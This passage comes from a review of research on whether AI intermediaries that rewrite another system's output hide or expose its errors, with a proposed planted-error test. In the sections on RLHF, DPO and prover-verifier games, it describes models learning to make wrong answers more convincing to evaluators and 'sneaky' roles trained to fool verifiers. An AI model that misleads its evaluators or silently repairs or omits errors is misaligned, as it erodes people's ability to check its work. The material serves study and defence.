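Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They had 125 undergraduates check worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The wrong solutions had planted errors of nine kinds, such as miscalculations, missing steps and faulty unit conversions. Participants judged whether each solution was right and named the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

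Each participant saw one of four layouts, all showing the same reasoning. One was plain text. The other three kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in view on the left, with the solution on the right, and gave each quantity its own colour on both sides. Each of the three showed the solution differently, as text revealed one step at a time, as simplified program code, or as a graph linking each number to those calculated from it.

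| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than plain text on verdicts and on finding the faulty step. They were also slightly faster on average, but no two layouts differed significantly in time. The improvement in verdicts was not significant for any single kind of error. The paper gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

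A bigger problem is that only one of the ten solutions each participant saw was right. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group. False alarms hardly affect the score, so a group that went from rejecting 20% of right solutions to rejecting 60% would lose only 4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted everyone to see all nine kinds of error without getting tired.

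The layouts may therefore have made participants more suspicious as well as more perceptive. Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because participants also got better at identifying which of a solution's four to seven steps was wrong. But with only about 31 judgments of correct solutions per group, the experiment is too small to show how many more correct answers readers would reject. Such rejections matter in ordinary use, where most answers are correct.

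### Tests with more right answers

Two other experiments used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and their results were less encouraging. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an interactive layout that divided solutions into self-contained steps. Clicking a step showed which earlier steps it relied on. Each of the 80 participants checked four solutions. Those who used the interactive layout rated it more useful and easier to use than the other participants rated ordinary text. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text, but the difference wasn't significant.

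Only 13 of the 37 people with the interactive layout recognized at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. That difference could also be due to chance. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the layout's benefits, since the model's output was about three times as long when each step had to stand alone. Part of the extra length was formatting code that participants didn't see.

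In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of colour alone. They had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. The 63 students saw either the coloured text or the same text without colours, and had two minutes to check each answer.

| | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
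| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Criterion c | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the average rates. Colour highlighting made the students quicker and more willing to accept an answer, and probably somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most answers are right in practice, so highlighting would still raise overall accuracy. If 90% of answers were right, accuracy would rise from about 78% to 82%. But the students would miss 45% of the errors instead of 28%, which isn't worth the gain in accuracy if a missed error means a wrong dose.

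### Plainer, more structured or more formal prose

Partly because of Zhou and colleagues' results, Zhu and colleagues tried rewriting explanations in a clearer style. They used Tulu3.1-8B, a small language model, to rewrite explanations by three models of similar size. One version put each calculation or claim in its own numbered step, another used formal and consistent wording, and the third was the shortened version described earlier. All three had to keep the original final answer.

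On grade-school mathematics, every style lowered all three models' v_bal, the score for how well explanations help raters judge answers. Numbered steps lowered it by 0.017 to 0.047 and formal wording by 0.015 to 0.040. Results on competition mathematics were mixed, and most changes on general-knowledge questions were small gains.

A clearer presentation helped in one study but not in the other, perhaps partly because the raters who judged Zhu and colleagues' rewrites were language models, which get no benefit from colour or from a problem that stays in view. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schröppel and Nguyen and colleagues tested people and also found no improvement in catching errors.

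The type of error may matter more. Zhou and colleagues planted each error in a known step of the solution, so a layout that separates the steps also isolates the error. The other three studies used mistakes models had made on their own. Such a mistake may start with a misreading of the problem and affect every later step, though each of those steps looks fine by itself.

Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same tagged steps, while Zhu and colleagues let a small model reword the steps. Rewording could remove a cue to an error, even though the model was told to keep every step. A fair test of the interactive layouts would use models' own mistakes and as many right answers as wrong ones.

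### Comparing an answer with other answers

Zhu and colleagues found two kinds of rewriting that did help, and both use information that the original explanation lacks. Reflect-and-rephrase gets this information from other answers to the same question, in two steps:

1. A model compares the explanation with the alternatives. It notes whether the final answers agree, where the reasoning differs, which version seems more reliable and which steps may be wrong.
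2. The model rewrites the explanation using these notes. It has to point out likely errors where they occur and word uncertain steps tentatively, but keep the original final answer.

Suppose a source system multiplies 5 mg/kg by 70 kg and gets 3,500 mg, while three further attempts give 350 mg. The rewrite would still end with 3,500 mg but would include a note that the multiplication is probably wrong.

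The table shows how much each method changed v_bal, given as a range across the three models. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw confident false answers from models.

| Rewrite | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
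| Formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Repetition cut | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Reflect-and-rephrase raised v_bal for every model on both kinds of mathematics, mainly by helping raters recognize wrong answers. Raters missed some of Tulu3.1-8B's wrong answers to grade-school problems when they saw the answer alone. They caught 42% of these with the original explanation and 61% with the rewrite.

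On TruthfulQA, the method lowered the share of previously missed errors that raters caught, from 42% to 20% for the same model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can check calculations for inconsistencies, but that factual claims need outside verification. Agreement among the alternatives may also have falsely reassured raters, since a model that has learned a common misconception may well repeat it in its other answers.

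The rewriting instructions also told the model not to mention the comparison, so a reader can't tell whether a tentative phrase came from the source or the intermediary, or whether one alternative disagreed or all did. "Three of four attempts gave 350 mg" would be more informative than "this step may be wrong".

### Checking each claim with a stronger model

For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method they call oracle-rephrase. The small model lists the claims in an explanation. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The small model then rewrites the explanation, adding notes in brackets only after the doubtful claims.

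This raised v_bal for all three models on both factual tests. On MMLU, raters had missed some of Llama 3.1-8B's wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. They caught 29% of these errors originally and 51% with the notes.

Oracle-rephrase requires a stronger model that knows the subject, and a developer who has one might just ask it the original question. The notes are more useful when the reader needs to know what the weaker system got wrong, or when the stronger model can check single claims but can't replace the source, such as a reading from a specialized instrument.

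Neither method has evidence from human readers. The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' study saw only original explanations. The language models that rated the rewrites may have followed the warnings without checking them, which would raise the score whenever the warnings were mostly right. A person who did the same would be trusting the intermediary's judgment, and a false warning would mislead them.

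### Hedging by the model's own confidence

Hedging a model's least confident answers takes fewer resources, but it barely raised v_bal in the test described earlier. Zhu and colleagues tried three measures of confidence: the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, a confidence score it gave when asked, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

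For each confidence measure, they ranked the answers and reworded a growing share of them to sound uncertain, starting with the least confident. v_bal usually peaked when either none or all of the answers were hedged. It would have peaked somewhere in between if low confidence were a good sign of error, so the models' confidence was too weak a guide to their mistakes.

Choosing between explanations by confidence didn't reliably help either. When the researchers picked whichever of five answers Llama 3.1-8B rated most likely to be true, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 4 percentage points, but v_bal fell by 0.050.

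### Arguing against an explanation

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should act as a devil's advocate and challenge attribution scores instead of only translating them into prose. It offers seven prompting strategies, such as having the model point out that two attribution methods disagree, show which small change to an input would reverse the prediction, or warn that the scores rest on assumptions that may not hold.

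In the earlier loan case, LIME and SHAP disagreed about the most important factor. A devil's advocate could have told the applicant this. It might also have reported how the predicted risk would change with a smaller loan. This would have drawn attention to the loan amount, which the original narrative left out.

Such objections depend on accurate facts. Someone has to run the predictor again to find out what a smaller loan would do, and has to apply both methods to report a disagreement between them. A language model given only a single table of scores might invent a plausible objection, as other models invented plausible reasons. Objections to correct predictions would also cause false alarms.

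One of the seven strategies could make errors harder to catch. Under this strategy, users who disagree with a prediction consider whether the model might have detected something they missed. That may help a user who is wrong, but it could also lead a user to drop a correct objection.

Suh and colleagues say that their strategies still need testing. The nearest evidence is Palod and colleagues' experiment, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers after reading cases for and against than after reading only a case in favour. But the groups were small, and using a language model to argue both sides isn't quite the same as using one to attack an explanation. People may also dislike being challenged. In an earlier study that Suh and colleagues cite, users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance.

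### A safer display for the drug dose

These findings suggest how an intermediary could present the wrong dose from the first example. Suppose it has removed the question mark and left the figures alone. A nurse might see this:

| Part of the display | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | 5 mg/kg, so about 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult (?) |
| Rewrite | 5 mg/kg, so about 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult. |
| Changes | Removed "(?)". |
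| Warning | 5 × 70 = 350, but the source gives 3,500 mg. Check both the rate and the total. |

When the original is shown beside the rewrite, the nurse can still see every cue in the source. The closest test is Warren and colleagues' experiment, which put evidence documents in the same window as an AI's verdict. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But the experiment had no comparison group without the documents, and the documents were evidence about a claim rather than the original version of a rewritten text.

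The list of changes matters most when the intermediary does more than tidy up. If it had corrected the total, the list would include "3,500 changed to 350". If it had explained the total as a loading dose, the list would mark the explanation as new. An ordinary program should make this list by comparing the two texts, because a language model's account of its own changes may be incomplete. A word-by-word list is of little use for a summary, because nearly everything changes, but a program could list just the figures and hedges that were lost.

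*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that shows each change a language model suggests, with added and deleted words in different colours. Users accept or dismiss the changes one at a time. In a test with emails, some suggestions contained false information. When participants saw only the individual changes, they kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate ones. When the editor also warned them about changes that added new information and suggested web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%. A separate audit of the finished emails brought the share of inaccuracies prevented or detected to 73%.

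Listing changes is not enough by itself, since participants accepted most of the false ones they saw. The test didn't include a version without the list, so it doesn't show how much the list helped. It also combined the warnings with the searches, so it doesn't separate their effects. The figures cover only inaccurate changes, so they don't show whether the warnings also led people to reject accurate ones. InkSync also relies on the language model to identify changes that add new information, and the model could fail to flag a silent correction.

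For the dose, an ordinary program can do the multiplication and write the warning. This would expose multiplication errors without false alarms, but it wouldn't expose a wrong rate. Asking the source system again might not either, because it could repeat the same error. To catch that, the program would have to compare the rate with a published reference dose, which would serve the same purpose as the stronger model in oracle-rephrase.

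Lukassen and colleagues recommend keeping such warnings outside the language model's prose, but they didn't test the idea. Zhu and colleagues got good results from notes within the text, but only with language models as readers, so the best position is uncertain. Separating the warning shows that the intermediary didn't write it, but someone who copies only the rewritten line into another record will leave the warning behind. The hospital's software could prevent this by copying the source line and the warning along with the dose.

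## Training an intermediary to leave errors visible

Notes, warnings and layouts improve individual rewrites. A developer could instead train the intermediary to leave errors visible by default. The usual training methods aren't designed for this, and some make wrong answers more persuasive.

### Accuracy without detectability

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training: the base model (which only continues text), supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the released version. At each stage they measured v_bal, their score for how well explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows Tulu3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics. "Missed" and "spotted" refer to the raters' verdicts before they saw an explanation, and the last column is the average for both groups of right answers.

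| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Missed errors, caught with the explanation | Spotted errors, still caught with the explanation | Right answers accepted with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% | 89.7% | 67% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% | 87.2% | 91% |
| DPO | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% | 82.4% | 93% |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% | 83.0% | 94% |

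Zhu and colleagues describe v_bal as stagnant while accuracy rises, which fits the last three stages. Between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, v_bal rose by 0.117, but almost all of the gain came from raters accepting more right answers, and they barely improved at catching wrong ones.

After DPO, raters caught 60% of the errors they had missed without an explanation, down from 72%. The researchers conclude that preference optimization makes explanations of wrong answers look more convincing. The drop is weak evidence on its own, because two comparisons in the paper report different results on this measure for the same released model and benchmark, 65.6% and 50.6%. That 15-point gap is larger than the 12-point drop after DPO.

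The pattern is firmer across both models and four benchmarks. In all eight cases, the share of already-spotted errors that raters still caught after reading the explanation fell at the DPO stage, by 2 to 6 percentage points. But raters also accepted more of the right answers they had wrongly rejected, also in all eight cases, and overall v_bal rose in six.

DPO therefore seems to have made explanations more persuasive whether or not the answer was right. If we weight missed and spotted errors equally, and do the same for right answers, the figures for Tulu3.1-8B give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.18 before DPO and 2.06 after. The criterion (c) rose from 0.27 to 0.47, which accounts for most of the change. The errors that remained after DPO may also have been harder to spot.

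Human readers have shown a larger effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward meant to reflect human approval. Approval rose, but the answers didn't necessarily become more correct. Evaluators' error rate in judging answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. A model trained with a reward for true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

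More accurate models tended to have lower v_bal. On grade-school mathematics, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 75–88% of problems correctly and had v_bal values of 0.76 to 0.80, while four larger models answered 93–98% correctly and had values of 0.57 to 0.65. One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which answered 90.3% of competition problems correctly and had the highest v_bal of the seven models on them, at 0.833.

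The scores for the strongest models depend on very few mistakes. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions has only about four answers marked wrong. If the answer key is wrong about even one of those, raters who correctly accept the model's answer will count as misled.

### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model partly on how easy its solutions are to check. One model, the prover, writes a solution, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether it is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems.

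At first, training rewarded the prover only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

The game adds an opponent by instructing the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it is helpful, and for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier when it is sneaky. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solutions, including incorrect ones that convinced the previous verifier, and another round begins.

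The roles matter because a prover that only has to convince the verifier can exploit its weaknesses. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, it eventually learned to write convincing wrong solutions. They ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Contractors were no more accurate at judging the resulting solutions in later rounds, although that comparison came from a flawed pilot study.

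The size of the verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had itself been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so being more suspicious of every solution couldn't have raised their accuracy. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end of the game, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were right. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to judge.

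This lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the prover was less accurate because it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's rough working into a readable proof.

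### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. A solver (the source system), trained only for correctness, answers each problem and then stays fixed. A translator (the intermediary) rewrites its solution, and a small verifier (the reader) judges the rewrite.

The translator has two roles, faithful and sneaky, and must convince the verifier in both. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, while the sneaky translator must end with a wrong answer. The sneaky translator sees the answer key, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

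Let τ be the faithful translator's text and τ′ the sneaky translator's. For any text z, let v(z) be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right. C(z) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. F(τ) is 1 if τ has the same answer as the solver and 0 otherwise. The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(τ), C(τ)) + ℓ(v(τ′), C(τ′))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the estimate matches the truth. The translator's utility is

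R_T = ½ E[r(v(τ), F(τ)) + r(v(τ′), 1 − C(τ′))]

The function r always gives a higher reward to a text that fits its role than to one that doesn't. If two texts both fit, r gives the higher reward to the more convincing one.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the game's equilibria, the states in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. They assume that the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the translator will respond as well as it can. A set of strategies is then an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

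- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every faithful translation with a right answer (completeness).
- The verifier gives a score of zero to every possible text with a wrong answer (soundness).

The proof relies on the sneaky translator. If some text with a wrong answer scored above zero, the sneaky translator would write it and the verifier would lose utility. A verifier that makes no mistakes would do better, so the original state can't have been an equilibrium. Similarly, a faithful translator that changed the solver's answer could always get a higher reward by restoring it.

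The argument assumes that a verifier that makes no mistakes is available. Such a verifier could simply have memorized the answer key, accepting every text that ends in the right number and rejecting the rest. All three conditions would then hold for any translator that copies the solver's answer, even one that deletes all the working. The theorem therefore doesn't show that translations become easier to check for a reader who needs the working.

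It also gives the translator no reason to expose the solver's mistakes. At equilibrium a wrong answer scores zero however the translator words it, and before equilibrium a more convincing version of a wrong answer scores higher. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to trick the verifier.

### Accuracy and agreement

The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. It ran for eight rounds on about 16,000 grade-school problems. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

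| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The 56.9% accuracy figure adds little to this, because a translator that copies the solver's answers is right exactly as often as the solver. Copying was also easy, since the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and required the translator to end with it.

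Still, the reader receives the solver's wrong answers unchanged. An intermediary that corrected some of them would have scored higher on accuracy but lower on agreement, so measuring both makes silent correction of the final answer easy to detect.

The 22.3% figure is a poor estimate of the gain from separation. Kim and Lee got it from their own version of the older game, with different models and several changes to the training, and they stopped after four rounds. They also note that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy regardless of the game.

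### The reward for a convincing mistake

The theorem's utility is always higher for a more convincing text. Kim and Lee report a different reward for the actual training. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier scores each one. The program converts the scores to logits, the logarithms of the odds that the answer is right. It then subtracts the average of the four logits from each one and divides by their standard deviation to get a normalized score v′.

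A faithful translation's reward depends on v′ and on whether the solver was right:

- A translation that changes the solver's answer earns −2.
- One that keeps the answer but has a v′ of zero or less also earns −2.
- One that keeps the answer and has a positive v′ earns v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if the solver was wrong.

Suppose all four translations keep the answer and have logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3. These correspond to estimates of 95%, 73%, 27% and 5% that the answer is right.

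| Logit | Normalized score v′ | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the training penalizes the most convincing translation by 1.34, but it penalizes the two translations that leave the verifier doubtful by 2 each. A translation of a wrong answer scores best when it is slightly more convincing than average.

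The effect on the translator can be calculated because the training method compares each translation's reward with the average of the other three. It makes a translation more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

| Logit | Difference if the solver was right | Difference if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.53 | +0.14 |
| 1 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| −1 | −1.93 | −0.74 |
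| −3 | −1.93 | −0.74 |

In this example, training makes both convincing versions of a wrong answer more likely and both doubtful versions less likely. The effect is in the same direction as for right answers, but weaker. It doesn't depend on how convincing the four versions are overall, since logits of −3, −5, −7 and −9 give the same rewards even though the verifier firmly rejects every version.

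The translator is also given the problem and the solution but isn't told whether the solver was right, so it would have to find the errors itself to treat right and wrong answers differently. If it can't, it has to learn the same style for both. With a solver that is right 57% of the time, the average differences in this example are +1.50, +1.33, −1.42 and −1.42, so training favors the most convincing style. The solver was probably right more often than that during training, because it had trained on the same problems as the translator, and this would strengthen the effect.

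A reward designed to keep errors visible would be higher for less convincing translations of a wrong answer. Removing the penalty for below-average scores would achieve this, because the four translations of a wrong answer, from most to least convincing, would then receive −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Kim and Lee leave other rewards to future work. They took the penalty from Kirchner and colleagues, who had found that it helped training settle.

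Such a reward could also teach the translator to signal its doubts through a quirk of style that the verifier detects but a person wouldn't notice. The verifier's success would then be weak evidence that human readers could spot the errors. Kirchner and colleagues found that such quirks arise easily. In their first round of training, a very small model could learn to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, apparently from surface features.

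### A right answer with a step missing

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows how the training changed the text. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and correctly answered 168.

Before the game, the translator explained this at length and kept both calculations. After eight rounds, it wrote a much shorter version that included the calculation of 126, left out the addition, and gave the answer as 168. Kim and Lee say that this version "gets straight to the point", but a reader who follows the working arrives at 126 and has to find the missing step.

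The sneaky translator's final version had the same working and gave the answer as 126, which matches the last line of the working. The faithful translator's answer doesn't match that line. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the steps would accept the sneaky translator's wrong solution and reject the faithful translator's correct one.

This is a single example, and a reader can easily add 42 and 126. But the translator's instructions were to explain every step and make no logical leaps, so the training worked against them. The verifier may not have needed the addition written out, since it also saw the problem and could learn from thousands of similar ones.

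The faithfulness measure couldn't have caught the omission because it compares only the final answers. It would also miss a translator that repairs or hides a faulty step. In the earlier dose example, a translator could change 5 mg/kg to 50 mg/kg, keep the 3,500 mg, and still count as perfectly faithful despite removing the contradiction.

Kim and Lee didn't test human readers. Kirchner and colleagues' human results are encouraging, but they come from a model that explained its own solutions, so they don't show whether people can find a solver's mistakes in a translator's text. The training also needs problems with known answers, so a developer could use it for arithmetic or dosing rules but would struggle to apply it to judgments like a radiologist's.

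### Training a model to report claims it disbelieves

Zahraei and colleagues tried to use training to remove a different fault, a model's tendency to change claims it disbelieves. This tendency had grown most during DPO.

The preferences behind that training are a likely weakness. The researchers used the reward model from Tulu-3's training to score summaries that two models wrote at successive points during DPO. On safety topics, the reward model gave unfaithful summaries a higher average score than faithful ones at all 18 points. The difference was significant at every point for OLMo-3 7B but at only four of ten for Tulu-3 8B.

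The researchers therefore rebuilt the preference pairs so that the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a disbelieved document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. They then ran a new DPO stage on the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 of these pairs. The 81.9% in the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Documents reported faithfully | After the original DPO | After DPO with rebuilt pairs |
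|---|---|---|
| Claims the model accepts | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Claims it was expected to reject | 74.1% | 86.7% |
| – safety topics | 55.2% | 85.0% |
| – facts and mathematics | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| – contested questions | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The gap between accepted and rejected claims fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Nearly all of the improvement was on safety topics, where the share of faithful summaries rose by about 30 points. The model was still unfaithful to about one in six documents on facts and mathematics. An intermediary that handles calculations or measurements would therefore have barely improved.

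Even on safety topics, the retraining seems to have prevented a loss of faithfulness more than it added any. Before any DPO, the same model reported 86.0% of these documents faithfully, about the same as after the retraining. A developer might get a similar result by skipping DPO, but the model would miss whatever else it learns from that stage. The retrained model may have missed this too, since the retraining used only pairs about faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues didn't measure how the retraining affected the model's abilities or safety, and they call doing so the obvious next step.

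**Steering** changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If two kinds of text consistently produce different activations, the difference defines a direction, and a researcher can shift the model's activations either way along it.

Zahraei and colleagues looked for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B. For 82 of their document pairs, they compared the activations for the version the model accepts with those for the version it rejects. One direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences.

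They first removed this component while the model summarized 30 documents on safety topics, chosen from cases where the two versions produced the least similar activations. The number of faithful summaries rose from 18 to 28, as 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one faithful summary became unfaithful. These counts relied on keyword matching. A language model judged a different set of six unfaithful cases and found that the change had fixed only four.

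In a larger test with 100 documents, pushing the activations along a similar direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. The benefit collapsed at about twice the strength that worked best.

A plain instruction may work as well. Telling the same model to report only the source raised its faithfulness on all 940 disbelieved documents from 85.0% to 93.5%. The two tests used different sets of documents, so they don't show which method is better, but the instruction is much easier to use.

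Steering might also stop the model from warning readers that a claim is false. The researchers checked which words the direction favours. One end favours words such as "according", which attribute a claim to its source, and the other favours words such as "despite", "although" and "unfortunately", which distance the writer from it. A model could use the second group to reverse or soften a claim, or to add a separate note that the claim is false. Gemma-3-27B often added such notes. An overall faithfulness score counts a summary as faithful with or without a note, so it wouldn't show whether steering had removed them.

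## Testing an intermediary with planted errors

A team can use the test below to check whether its intermediary hides errors. The test combines methods from several published experiments, but no published study appears to have run all of them together.

1. Collect source outputs in matched pairs that are identical except for one error, such as "5 mg/kg, so 350 mg for a 70 kg adult" and "5 mg/kg, so 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult".
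2. Run both through the intermediary, with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
3. Show each reader either the original or the rewrite of one output from each pair. A reader who saw both 350 and 3,500 would know that one of them was wrong.
4. Ask whether the answer is right and, if not, where the error is. Use equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.
5. Compare the hit rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for originals and rewrites.
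6. Compare each rewrite with its source and record what the intermediary did with each error cue.

### What each part prevents

**Matched pairs** keep a team from mistaking a difference in subject or style for the effect of an error, and FaithGap uses them for the same reason. The correct outputs in the pairs show how well the system works without an error. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents solved 120 arithmetic problems in stages. A pipeline built on Llama-3.1-8B got 20% of the answers right without a planted error and 13% with a wrong number planted at the first stage. The difference was eight problems, which could be chance, so the 13% score alone would have made the error look more damaging than the comparison suggests.

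A placebo rewrite, like those Lukassen and colleagues used, is written for a different item. It shows whether fluent text alone changes readers' judgments, but only if readers also see the source's figures. When the rewrite replaces the source, a better control is a second rewrite of the same length and style in which an editor has preserved every cue. If readers catch more errors with the edited version, the problem is what the intermediary omitted rather than how polished its text is.

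**Inputs outside the source system's normal range** matter because an intermediary can seem harmless on ordinary cases, as the energy narratives did until the researchers corrupted the forecaster's inputs. Those corrupted inputs were extreme, but a real meter might drift slowly, so a team should test both kinds of error. It should also test what happens when the source fails completely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the controlling model, and the surrounding software delivered a final answer that no agent had written.

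A test needs **several kinds of error** because a single detection rate depends heavily on the mix of errors planted. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, changed figures taken from company filings and asked four models to find the changes without seeing the filings. The models caught 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which were more often plausible. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a similar test with 145 errors in manuscripts. The better of two models found about 70% of the faulty statistical claims, but neither found any of the reversed trends.

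### Scoring the intermediary

Scoring each rewrite separately shows whether the intermediary removed a cue or the readers overlooked it, which can't be determined from the readers' verdicts alone. Here are four possible rewrites of the wrong dose.

| Score | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 mg/kg, so 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult. (These figures don't agree.) |
| Kept | The patient weighs 70 kg. At 5 mg/kg, the dose is 3,500 mg. |
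| Removed | The adult dose is 3,500 mg. |
| Repaired | 5 mg/kg, so 350 mg for a 70 kg adult. |

A repair that also gives the original figure counts as flagged. The team should count silent repairs separately, because a reader who accepts a corrected dose hasn't missed an error. For a fair comparison, it should exclude both the original and reformatted versions of those items from the hit rates. It should also score the correct outputs, since an intermediary that flags everything would otherwise look perfect.

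A language model can do much of this scoring. Zahraei and colleagues used a model judge to sort summaries into eight types. Its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.87 on the exact type.

The intermediary's working notes are also worth checking. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that was tested on 115 papers, each with one planted error, and found 27% of the errors. In some of the failures, the reviewer had identified the error in its log but left it out of the final review. An intermediary that fails this way needs different instructions about what to report rather than better error detection.

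### A word swapped in the model's own text

Some models carry on even when the text they are continuing is plainly wrong. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this by altering models' answers during generation. Each time a model produced the word "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. The test covered 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each was tested on all 10,100 combinations of 100 factual questions and 101 substitute words.

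Three language models labelled the answers by majority vote. An answer could have more than one label.

| Label | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Flagged: remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Corrected: still gave the right answer | 12–48% |
| Derailed: became incoherent or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

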